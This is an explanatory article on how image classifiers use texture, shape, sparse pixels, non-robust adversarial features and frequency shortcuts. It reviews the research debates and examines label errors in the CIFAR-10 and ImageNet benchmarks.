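Both men also worked on the best-known test of whether ordinary networks rely more on texture or on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues noted that "ImageNet object recognition could, in principle, be achieved through texture recognition alone", and proposed that convolutional networks do depend more on texture than on overall shape.

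Their cue-conflict test uses style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The cat with an elephant's skin is one of its images. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 broad classes, and the networks chose from the same 16. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

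Answers that match neither don't count. People's shape bias was 96%. AlexNet's was 43%, GoogLeNet's 31%, ResNet-50's 22% and VGG-16's 17%.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, got a similar result with a simpler method. They filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object and showed them to VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. The network's top prediction matched the shape for only five of them. The correct shape ranked 209th on average among the network's 1,000 outputs, compared with about 500th for a random ordering, so the outline had some influence. It mattered more for manufactured and rigid objects than for animals.

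The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, finds networks' preference for texture understandable. Far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, and a network's first layers detect local features such as lines and edges. A square object that fills 36% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture covers about 18,000 pixels, of which only about 530 lie on its outline.

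### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label. This made small patches much less useful for classification. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached a top-5 accuracy of about 10% when trained and tested on the repainted pictures, compared with 70% on ordinary ones. The version with 33-pixel patches reached about 49% on the repainted pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 still reached 79%, so it must have learned to use larger structures.

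ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% when it was trained on pictures that made texture useless. The architecture was unchanged, so a convolutional ResNet-50 can rely more on shape than on texture, at least in this test.

Training on repainted pictures also transferred better to ordinary photographs than the reverse. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures had a top-5 accuracy of about 83% on ordinary photographs, while one trained only on ordinary photographs scored about 16% on repainted ones. Training on both kinds and then further on ordinary photographs gave a top-1 accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 76.1% for standard training. That is a gain of about 300 of the 50,000 validation pictures, so discouraging the use of texture would make little difference to anyone competing on ImageNet. The gain may not come from shape, because Burgert and colleagues, whose experiments are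 described below, cite a finding that repainting can make networks more robust whether or not it raises their shape bias.

### Problems with the conflicting images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to how the cue-conflict test was built:

1. The "texture" of an object brings other information with it, including its colour and pieces of its contours. In one image, a boat repainted with the texture of a chair also contains recognisable parts of chairs.
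2. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. The texture of a clock fills the whole picture while the airplane's shape occupies only part of it, which favours any network that adds up local evidence.
3. People answered by clicking icons that showed each class as a silhouette. Anyone unsure which cue to follow may have matched the outline in the picture to the outline on the button.

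They also argue that when cues conflict, a network's choice shows which cue stands out more, and that the network may still depend heavily on the other cue. The same distinction applies to backgrounds, since a misleading background conflicts with the object while a blank one only removes a cue.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that many of the images are hard to recognise. The test contains 1,280 images made from only 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources, and the procedure doesn't ensure that the two cues are equally strong. For example, a keyboard repainted with elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.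 The human shape bias of 96% may therefore be partly due to textures that people couldn't identify.

The scoring is another problem. A network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures correctly has the same shape bias as one that names 80% and 20%, although the second recognises ten times as many of both. The test also limits the answers to preselected classes. If a network's top guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit isn't on the list, the test records "cat". Averaged over the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues examined, accuracy with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available was 4% for shape and 21% for texture. With the restricted list it was 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and images.

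The results still show a bias towards texture under either way of counting, so these flaws make the size of the bias uncertain but do not reverse it. Kim and colleagues' replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images, using ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. The same kind of network named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures correctly. It clearly has some information about shape, though the shape classes were chosen because their shapes are distinctive.

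### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues' alternative is to weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy is left. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 16 broad classes and made four altered copies of each:

- For global shape, they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles.
- For local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly spares edges.
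- For colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any given picture, again for a fifth of a second. This time they chose from written class names, which removes the problem with the icons. The table gives accuracy on altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
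|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

EfficientNet and ConvNeXtV2 are convolutional networks, and the last three are vision transformers. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they reduced texture, which would be unlikely if it identified objects mainly by fine surface patterns.

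But the alterations differ a great deal in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured their effects on ImageNet pictures and found that a nearly identical bilateral filter leaves about 52% of the original texture, while shuffling a six-by-six grid leaves about 18% of the shape information. Comparing 80% with 28% therefore compares a moderate reduction in texture with a heavy reduction in shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them.

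Shuffling also damages all kinds of local evidence. The largest BagNet uses 33-pixel patches, and a tile in the six-by-six grid is about 37 pixels wide, so a patch fits inside a single tile in only about 2% of possible positions. Nearly all patches would therefore contain a false edge where unrelated tiles meet, and a classifier that ignored arrangement could still do badly on shuffled images. Burgert and colleagues mention these block-like edges as a possible cause of errors.

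Comparing people and networks on the same alteration is safer. Reducing texture cost people 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 about 20%. It cost the network with modern training 13%, and CLIP only 5%. On this evidence the standard network does depend on texture more than people do, but it is also more fragile than people under every other alteration in the table. (The pictures were mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so its difficulties didn't come from unclear originals.)

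High accuracy on shuffled tiles is also ambiguous evidence about shape. A network that keeps 62% of its accuracy can identify many objects from disconnected pieces, which is useful when part of an object is hidden, but this doesn't show that it uses the overall outline when the outline is there. People can use both pieces and outlines, and testing whether networks can too requires pictures in which the outline is the only cue.

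### Outlines without surfaces

In an *iScience* study with Mugihiko Kato as first author, a team led by Biyu He at the New York University Grossman School of Medicine compared more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods with people. According to the Swiss news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026), the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a pattern, such as fur with no visible contour, or many small copies of an object packed together, which keeps the internal details but removes the usual outline.

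When the silhouette was the only cue, the networks consistently did worse than people. None of them fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. The range of networks makes this stronger evidence than tests on a few older ones. However, some of the gap could come from unfamiliarity, because silhouettes are probably rare in the networks' training pictures, while people know them from signs and drawings.

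Baker and colleagues had already tried to test the effects of outline and local contour separately. When they disrupted an object's global shape but kept its local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for the intact shapes. When they kept the overall shape but altered the fine detail of the contour, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. The networks therefore respond to shape, but mostly to short stretches of edge.

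*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five top-performing networks on computer models of objects covered with the wrong texture. When only the outer contour showed the shape, the networks labelled the object by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, so texture no longer dominated. People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials, but their task was different because the researchers told them which cue to use and gave the networks no instruction. Still, the networks' problem here was more that they often failed to recognise the shape than that they preferred texture.

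Kriegeskorte's description of texture as "shape at a fine scale" suggests why both sides of this debate can cite good experiments. A short piece of contour counts as texture for someone interested in overall form, but as local shape for Burgert and colleagues. The claim that standard networks rely on small-scale evidence, and use overall outlines much less well than people do, has held up across several kinds of test, but the narrower claim that surface pattern matters to them more than any kind of shape has not. *What do visual neural networks learn* (2025), a review in the *Annual Review of Vision Science*, argues that the networks have learned fairly low-level cues that work extremely well on internet images but poorly on many others that people classify effortlessly.

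### Dataset, recipe or architecture

ImageNet makes this behaviour possible because local evidence is enough for a high score. Burgert and colleagues also found that the data affect which cues a network uses. They trained ResNet-50s on ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite images with the same simple recipe. Reducing texture had little effect on the networks trained on photographs but substantially lowered accuracy on satellite images, where a class such as "field" is largely a pattern. Most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour. Neither the architecture nor the basic recipe can explain these differences.

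The training recipe matters at least as much on ImageNet itself. Going from standard to modern training raised ResNet-50's retained accuracy under local disruption from 28% to 62%. DeiT, which has essentially the same architecture as ViT but a different recipe, kept 73% to ViT's 64%. Some of the improvement could come from training on similar images, since modern recipes often include pasting a rectangle from one training picture into another, which produces straight seams like those between shuffled tiles. But Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith found in 2020, using cue-conflict images, that alterations to the training pictures affect shape bias much more than architecture does. Cropping less tightly and adding blur, noise and colour changes produced networks that classified by shape most of the time. A tight crop often cuts off the outline, which makes the outline less useful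 to a network trained on such crops.

These recipes are also some evidence against the idea that competition on ImageNet favours local cues. Researchers developed the modern ResNet-50 recipe to raise ImageNet accuracy, and it made the network less dependent on texture and on intact local shape.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, attributes the texture bias of purely feed-forward convolutional networks to their architecture. He argues that more data or altered training images won't fix it, because the networks lack a way to integrate parts into a whole. The accompanying paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, compares conflict and suppression tests on simple, controlled images. It finds that standard convolutional networks favor texture over global shape when the two conflict, and warns against mistaking sensitivity to local contours for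 an understanding of shape.

That warning applies to several of the results against him. Repainted photographs keep their local contours, so a shape bias of 81% doesn't prove that the network had learned to use whole outlines. But a ResNet-50 switches from texture to shape when only its training pictures change, which fits poorly with his claim that the texture preference itself comes from the architecture. Architecture may well contribute. EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy under local disruption, and Burgert and colleagues take such cases to suggest that better training alone isn't enough and that design or limited capacity may still play a role. The silhouette results aren't evidence of a weakness specific to convolution either, because Kato and He tested networks of many different designs and people outperformed them all.

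## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

People can easily spot the watermark in ImageNet's carton images, and a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin makes a network's reliance on texture obvious. Other regularities are much harder to point out. Researchers have found networks that classify pictures correctly from scattered pixels, from changes too faint to notice, or from a small part of the picture's fine and coarse detail. Finding each of these patterns required a trained network, so the pattern may be specific to that network rather than a property of the dataset.

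### A few dozen pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how little of a picture a network needs. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that a network assigns to its first guess $c$ for picture $x$, and let $x_S$ be the same picture with every pixel outside a set $S$ replaced by the average value over all images. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set $S$ for which

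$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

They found these subsets by backward selection. Starting from the complete picture, the procedure tries masking each remaining pixel in turn and permanently masks the one whose removal lowers the confidence least. It repeats this until every pixel is masked, then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so this takes about half a million runs of the network. An ImageNet picture would take about four billion, so there they used a faster approximation that masks 100 pixels at a time.

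On CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks needed an average of 2.2–2.5% of a picture, or about 25 pixels, to reach 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues also kept just 51 pixels (5%) of every picture. The network ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of these sparse test pictures and 95.2% of the complete ones, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the sparse versions. A new ResNet18 trained only on sparse pictures classified 95.0% of the sparse test pictures correctly.

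Four people tried the same task on 100 pictures that the networks had classified correctly with high confidence. They got 19% right when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40% when they saw 30%, and 68% when they saw half. Guessing would score 10%, and people get about 94% of complete CIFAR-10 pictures right. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people. They also found overinterpretation in a network trained to resist small changes to the pixels.

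The ImageNet results are weaker. When new networks were trained and tested on 10% of the pixels, Inception v3, a convolutional network, lost about 6 points of top-1 accuracy and ResNet-50 lost 10. Some of the pixels that mattered were also meaningful context cues. They traced the plate and table for a pizza and included bamboo for a giant panda, though a person might not recognise these from scattered dots.

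### When the choice of pixels gives away the answer

The 51 pixels come unchanged from the original photograph, but a trained network selected the ones that best supported its own initial prediction. Their arrangement could therefore reveal that prediction even if their colours carried no information. For example, if the selection procedure kept the top rows of every picture that the network labelled "cat" and the bottom rows of every "dog", a new network could infer the label from the pixels' positions. The number of ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024 corresponds to nearly 300 bits of information, and identifying one of ten classes takes less than four.

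Carter and colleagues' own figures allow a check. They trained new networks on pixels that a different kind of network had chosen:

| Pixels chosen by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Nobody (complete pictures) | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |

Accuracy on sparse pictures depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels, while accuracy on complete pictures depends on which network classifies them. ResNet20, the weakest of the three networks, does better on the 51 pixels chosen by ResNet18 than on the complete pictures. Removing 95% of a picture probably helps only because the choice of pixels carries information about ResNet18's more accurate classification.

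Carter and colleagues instead conclude that the pixels contain valid signals that don't depend on the network that chose them, because a new network of any design can learn from them. But networks trained on complete pictures did poorly on pixels chosen by another network. On the pixels that one ResNet18 chose and classified with 94.8% accuracy, a second ResNet18 trained in the same way scored 25.8%, ResNet20 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns and that each network happens to learn some of them. That is possible, but leakage would produce the same result, since a network needs training to use another's selections. This also matters for the comparison with people, because the volunteers had no training on sparse pictures either, and their score of 19% isn't far below the other networks' 26–29%.

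Choosing the pixels at random rules out leakage. New networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 picture scored 50–54%, so a few dozen pixels carry real information about the class, though far less than the headline figure suggests. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5% top-1 accuracy with a random 10% of pixels, against 71.4% with selected pixels. Its top-5 accuracy was slightly higher with random pixels, 85.4% against 83.7%, but with ResNet-50 the selected pixels did slightly better. A random tenth of an ImageNet picture at Inception's resolution is nearly 9,000 pixels, about as many as in a square thumbnail 95 pixels wide. People could probably recognise many objects from that, but Carter and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10.

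Researchers could test for leakage directly by selecting pixels that support a randomly chosen class instead of the network's first guess. If a new network could learn to predict the random class from those pixels, the selection itself would reveal the label. A well-known experiment does something similar with a different kind of pattern.

### A cat labelled "bird"

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network mislabel it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these alterations work because they change patterns that help predict the label. Many researchers had previously regarded such failures as flaws in the networks.

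Their definitions use two classes, coded $y = +1$ (bird, say) and $y = -1$ (cat). A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if the product of label and feature averages at least $\rho$ over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \geq \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if that average is still at least $\gamma$ after an adversary has made the most damaging change $\delta$ to each picture, chosen from a set $\Delta(x)$ of permitted small changes:

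$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\,\Big] \geq \gamma$$

Suppose a feature equals +1 for 90% of birds and −1 for the rest, and the reverse for cats. Its usefulness is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If an invisible change to the image can shift the feature by at most 0.1, its usefulness stays at or above 0.7. If the change can shift it by 2, its usefulness can fall to −1.2, and the feature then points to the wrong class. A feature like this, which predicts the label but can be reversed by a very small change to the pixels, is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

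To find out whether CIFAR-10 contains such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. Take a photograph of a cat and a network $C$ with ordinary training. The researchers choose a target class $t$, here "bird", and adjust the pixels to make the network favour that class, without moving further than a small distance $\varepsilon$ from the original:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\leq\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

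$L_C$ is the network's error when the label is $t$. The altered picture still looks like the same cat, but the network classifies it as a bird. The researchers label it "bird", do the same to every other training picture, and train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. Then they test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. In one version each picture got a random target. In the other, each class had a fixed one, so that, for instance, every cat became a "bird". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which has a small number of broad classes:

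| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, what people can see in the pictures is unrelated to the labels, so a CIFAR-10 network that relied on it would score about 10%. With fixed targets, such a network would do worse, because it would learn that things that look like cats are birds and get almost every real photograph wrong. The network actually trained on fixed targets labelled 43.7% of real photographs correctly, although it had never seen a correctly labelled picture. The most natural explanation is that it learned from the faint alterations, and that ordinary pictures of birds contain something similar.

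The alterations might contain traces of visible features, such as a very faint wing. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy in the random version. The traces can't easily explain the result in the fixed version, because there the visible features would lead a model away from the correct answer.

The benchmark rewards networks for using these features, so anyone competing for the top score would lose by giving them up. Researchers can reduce a network's reliance on them through adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to mislead it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) replicated the CIFAR-10 experiments and reports 94.1% accuracy on unaltered test pictures with ordinary training and 87.8% with adversarial training. Adversarial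 training also makes learning harder in other ways, so the loss of non-robust features may not explain the whole gap of about six points.

### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 briefly on CIFAR-10, to about 63% accuracy, then replaced the training labels with the network's predictions and removed every picture it had classified correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 pictures, all with wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

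Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly reconstructs the old one, a process known as distillation. In another experiment supporting this explanation, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

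In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that this is a kind of distillation but argue that it supports their case. A half-trained network might label a horse on a green field as a frog because many frogs in CIFAR-10 are on green. A new network trained on such mistakes learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. The first network passes a feature to the second, and this helps only because the feature was already useful.

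That answer is reasonable, but it also shows that the two experiments test different things. Wallace kept the pictures that the network had misclassified, so visible features like a green background can explain the labels. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target label without looking at the individual picture. A green background therefore doesn't affect whether a cat is labelled "bird", and the information that predicts the label has to be in the alteration. Wallace is right that learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself prove that invisible patterns exist, but the fixed-target version is stronger evidence for them.

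Another experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Preetum Nakkiran designed alterations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and Crawford and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10. New networks trained on images with ordinary alterations scored 62.0% (random targets) and 33.4% (fixed targets), roughly in line with the original results. Those trained on images with alterations that fooled only the original network scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. The labels matched the original network's answers in both cases, so both kinds of alteration should have worked if copying those answers were enough. The new networks learned about real photographs only from alterations that also fool other networks.

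### Other accounts of the same alterations

Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples come in two kinds. Some use non-robust features, while others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots in one network. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and measured how much an alteration changed the copies' average output. When they allowed each pixel to change by only one of 255 brightness levels, 64% of the successful alterations had little effect on the copies. When they allowed eight levels, hardly any did. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs, so the title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper overstates the case. Ilyas and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, and their claim about the dataset doesn't depend on how common the bugs are.

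Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the patterns should be called useful at all. They argue that a useful feature should help under many ways of training, not just when a network learns from labels. They trained networks without labels in three ways: to recognise two altered versions of the same picture as a match, to fill in missing patches, or to remove noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned.

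For this, Li and colleagues used another of Ilyas and colleagues' constructions, which changes an unrelated picture until a chosen network's last internal layer responds to it as it did to the original picture. The new picture contains mostly non-robust features if the network had ordinary training, and mostly robust ones if it had adversarial training. Li and colleagues divided the accuracy from each set of pictures by the accuracy from ordinary pictures and took the lowest ratio across all the training methods. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones, although the two had been almost equally useful when networks learned from labels.

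Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their result shows that the patterns are less general than Ilyas and colleagues suggest, but not that they fail to predict the labels. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to make it use a pattern too faint to change how the picture looks, even if that pattern is a good sign of a bird. The scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come mostly from networks trained on labels, and these patterns help those networks. Li and colleagues also didn't test the relabelled pictures, which are the main evidence for non-robust features.

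*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition inside the network, which represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Normally few features are active at once, so the overlap does little harm. But an attacker can change many unrelated features slightly, and the combined spillover activates a feature that shouldn't be active. On this account, the alteration that makes the network classify a cat as a bird need not resemble anything in pictures of birds. It could be a mixture of tiny amounts of fur, wheel and sky that adds up to "bird" in that network.

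In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis showed that more superposition made networks easier to fool and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to estimate superposition indirectly from how well a second network could reconstruct the first one's internal activity. The evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples is good for toy networks and suggestive for real ones. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the relabelling result occurs because the alterations combine useful parts of the original network's machinery. They didn't test this explanation, which requires the new network to share enough of the old one's overlaps for what it learns to carry over to real birds. If the explanation holds up, the experiment would reveal less about hidden patterns in CIFAR-10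 than Ilyas and colleagues believe.

### Frequency shortcuts

A picture can also be described as a sum of waves. For one colour channel of a picture $N$ pixels wide and high, the brightness at position $(u, v)$ is

$$x(u,v) = \sum_{k,l} A_{kl}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(ku+lv)}{N} + \varphi_{kl}\right)$$

Each term is a pattern of parallel stripes that repeats $k$ times across the picture and $l$ times down it, with strength $A_{kl}$ and position $\varphi_{kl}$. Low-frequency terms have broad stripes, which describe gradual changes such as a sky getting lighter towards the horizon, while high-frequency terms have narrow stripes, which describe fur, mesh and sharp edges. An experimenter can remove some of the terms, add up the rest, and feed the resulting image to a network.

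Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise an ImageNet class. Trying every combination is impossible, so they searched in six stages. At each stage they sampled many random sets containing 60% of the remaining frequencies, kept the sets that gave the lowest error for the class, and divided the frequencies more finely for the next stage. After six stages, $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of the frequencies remain.

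Wang and colleagues tested two convolutional networks and two that use transformer layers. All four could recognise some classes from images that kept only a small share of their frequencies. The extreme case was "window screen". ResNet18 recognised 66% of complete pictures of window screens, but 94% of the versions with only 5% of the frequencies. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relies mostly on those frequencies and has learned little else about the class.

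The problem with this reading is that the 94% covers only pictures of window screens. It doesn't measure how often the network would give the same label to a filtered dog or teapot. A picture made from a few sets of stripes may well look like a mesh whatever it originally showed. If the network labels most filtered pictures "window screen", it will get nearly all the window screens right, even if it made little use of those frequencies in the complete pictures. Filtering pictures of other classes in the same way and counting how many get the label "window screen" would settle this. The objection applies less to the wider pattern in the results. Classes with frequency shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on complete ImageNet pictures, but lower accuracy on drawings, toys and other renditions that don't preserve the usual surface detail.

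People can see many of these patterns. Wang and colleagues say that they mostly correspond to textures, and anybody can see a texture like the mesh of a window screen. But people can't tell from looking at a dataset which frequencies will be enough for a network to classify the images. The patterns also differ from non-robust features, because small adversarial alterations hardly affect textures. Classes with strong frequency shortcuts were more robust to these alterations.

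CIFAR-10 seems less prone to low-frequency shortcuts than some specialised datasets. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared it with datasets where fine patterns matter more than an object's outline, including images of fabrics, types of ground and tissue under a microscope. They removed frequencies progressively, starting with the lowest, and trained a new network at each step. They also removed single frequency bands from the test images to measure how much accuracy depended on each band.

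On the tissue, fabric and ground pictures, networks depended heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, which mostly carry shading and camera effects. Removing those frequencies from the training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10%. The networks had been using a poor cue while a better one was available, much as Shah and colleagues' networks did in their artificial data. On CIFAR-10, networks used a wider range of frequencies, and removing the lowest ones raised accuracy by only 0.6%, not much more than the 0.3% variation between runs.

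The more even use of frequencies on CIFAR-10 probably reflects its subject matter rather than the small size of its pictures. When Şirin and colleagues shrank the ground pictures from 224 to 56 pixels, the lowest frequency's contribution to accuracy rose from 28% to 47%, so small pictures should make networks rely more on low frequencies. These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who count any small set of frequencies that is enough to identify a class. Şirin and colleagues count low frequencies that a network overuses to the point of losing accuracy. Only the sets that Wang and colleagues count help to explain high scores, and a benchmark can have many of them even if it has few overused low frequencies.

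### Artefacts or properties of the photographed world

A pattern that nobody can see may predict which pictures show birds and still have nothing to do with birds. Buckner argues that the debate over non-robust features has relied too much on a choice between signal and noise. The relabelling experiment makes it unlikely that the patterns are just noise, but they could still be artefacts, like lens flare. He also gives an example from his time living in Germany, when he used to cycle through a forest where sunlight flickering between the trees gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shimmering shape in his field of vision. He never had these auras anywhere else, so the aura predicted the forest perfectly, but it wasn't part of the forest.

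He warns just as strongly against the opposite mistake of treating a pattern as an artefact only because people can't see it. For example, some birds' plumage looks plain to people but has real colours that are vivid to animals with an additional type of colour receptor.

Buckner's artefacts include some that the network produces and others that come from the dataset. To identify them, he suggests, among other things, tracing what causes each kind of feature and checking whether very different methods find the same one. Carter and colleagues' pixels do badly on that check, since even a second network of the same design could make little use of them. Non-robust features do better, because alterations made for one network often fool networks of other designs, and new networks can learn from them. But Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained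 by different methods, so some of the overlap between networks may come from how they were trained.

Even if all networks agreed, the patterns they use could still come from the way the dataset was made. Every network trained on CIFAR-10 has learned from pictures found through the same search engines and shrunk to 32 pixels by the same researchers. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained networks to tell datasets apart and found that networks can pick up traces of resizing. If one class contained more pictures from large originals than another, such traces could help predict the label. CIFAR-10's test pictures would show the same link, so the relabelling experiment can't distinguish it from a faint pattern in real feathers.

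Whether it matters that a network has learned the resizing trace rather than the feather depends on the purpose, as Buckner says of artefacts in general. Researchers can test which it has learned by photographing birds and cats with several cameras, processing all the pictures in the same way, and checking whether the network still responds to the pattern.

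## Wrong labels, ambiguous labels and duplicate images

The labels on the test pictures come from the same process as the pictures and have their own regularities. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues found that every picture in ImageNet's validation class "canoe" shows a kayak. ImageNet has no kayak class, so a classifier is marked correct on these pictures only if it calls a kayak a canoe. OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to class names, got 48% of them right when the class name was "canoe" and 100% when the researchers changed it to "kayak". A network trained on ImageNet can learn to call kayaks canoes from the training pictures, many of which also show kayaks.

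### How high a perfect classifier could score

Suppose a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong. A classifier that always names the true class then scores $1-e$. More generally, if a classifier gets a share $a$ of the correctly labelled pictures right and repeats a share $b$ of the wrong labels, its score is

$$s = (1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

Since $a$ can't exceed 1, any score above $1-e$ means that the classifier repeated at least a share $(s-1+e)/e$ of the wrong labels.

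Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated the share of wrong labels, $e$, in ten datasets. They used a trained network's predictions to pick out images with suspicious labels, then showed each image to five Mechanical Turk workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this standard, 54 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test labels (0.54%) and 2,916 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation labels (5.83%) are wrong.

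Workers clearly rejected only 22 of the 54 CIFAR-10 labels counted as wrong. For the other 32 images, no answer won a majority, and the original label may well be right. If all 54 labels are wrong, a classifier that repeats none of them can score at most 99.46%, so the best Vision Transformer, which scored 99.50%, must have repeated at least four. Counting only the 22 rejected labels raises the limit to 99.78%, and a classifier could then score 99.50% without repeating any of them.

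On ImageNet the limit is 94.17%, above CoCa's 91.00%, the highest score on CodeSOTA's leaderboard. However, the workers saw only the 11% of labels that looked suspicious. When experts examined a sample of the rest, they found problems with 16%, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of the share of wrong labels in ImageNet to about 20%. The limit would then be about 80%, which many models have passed.

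### False labels, incomplete labels and overlapping classes

The estimates differ so much because "wrong" covers several problems. Some labels are false. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives examples such as a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill".

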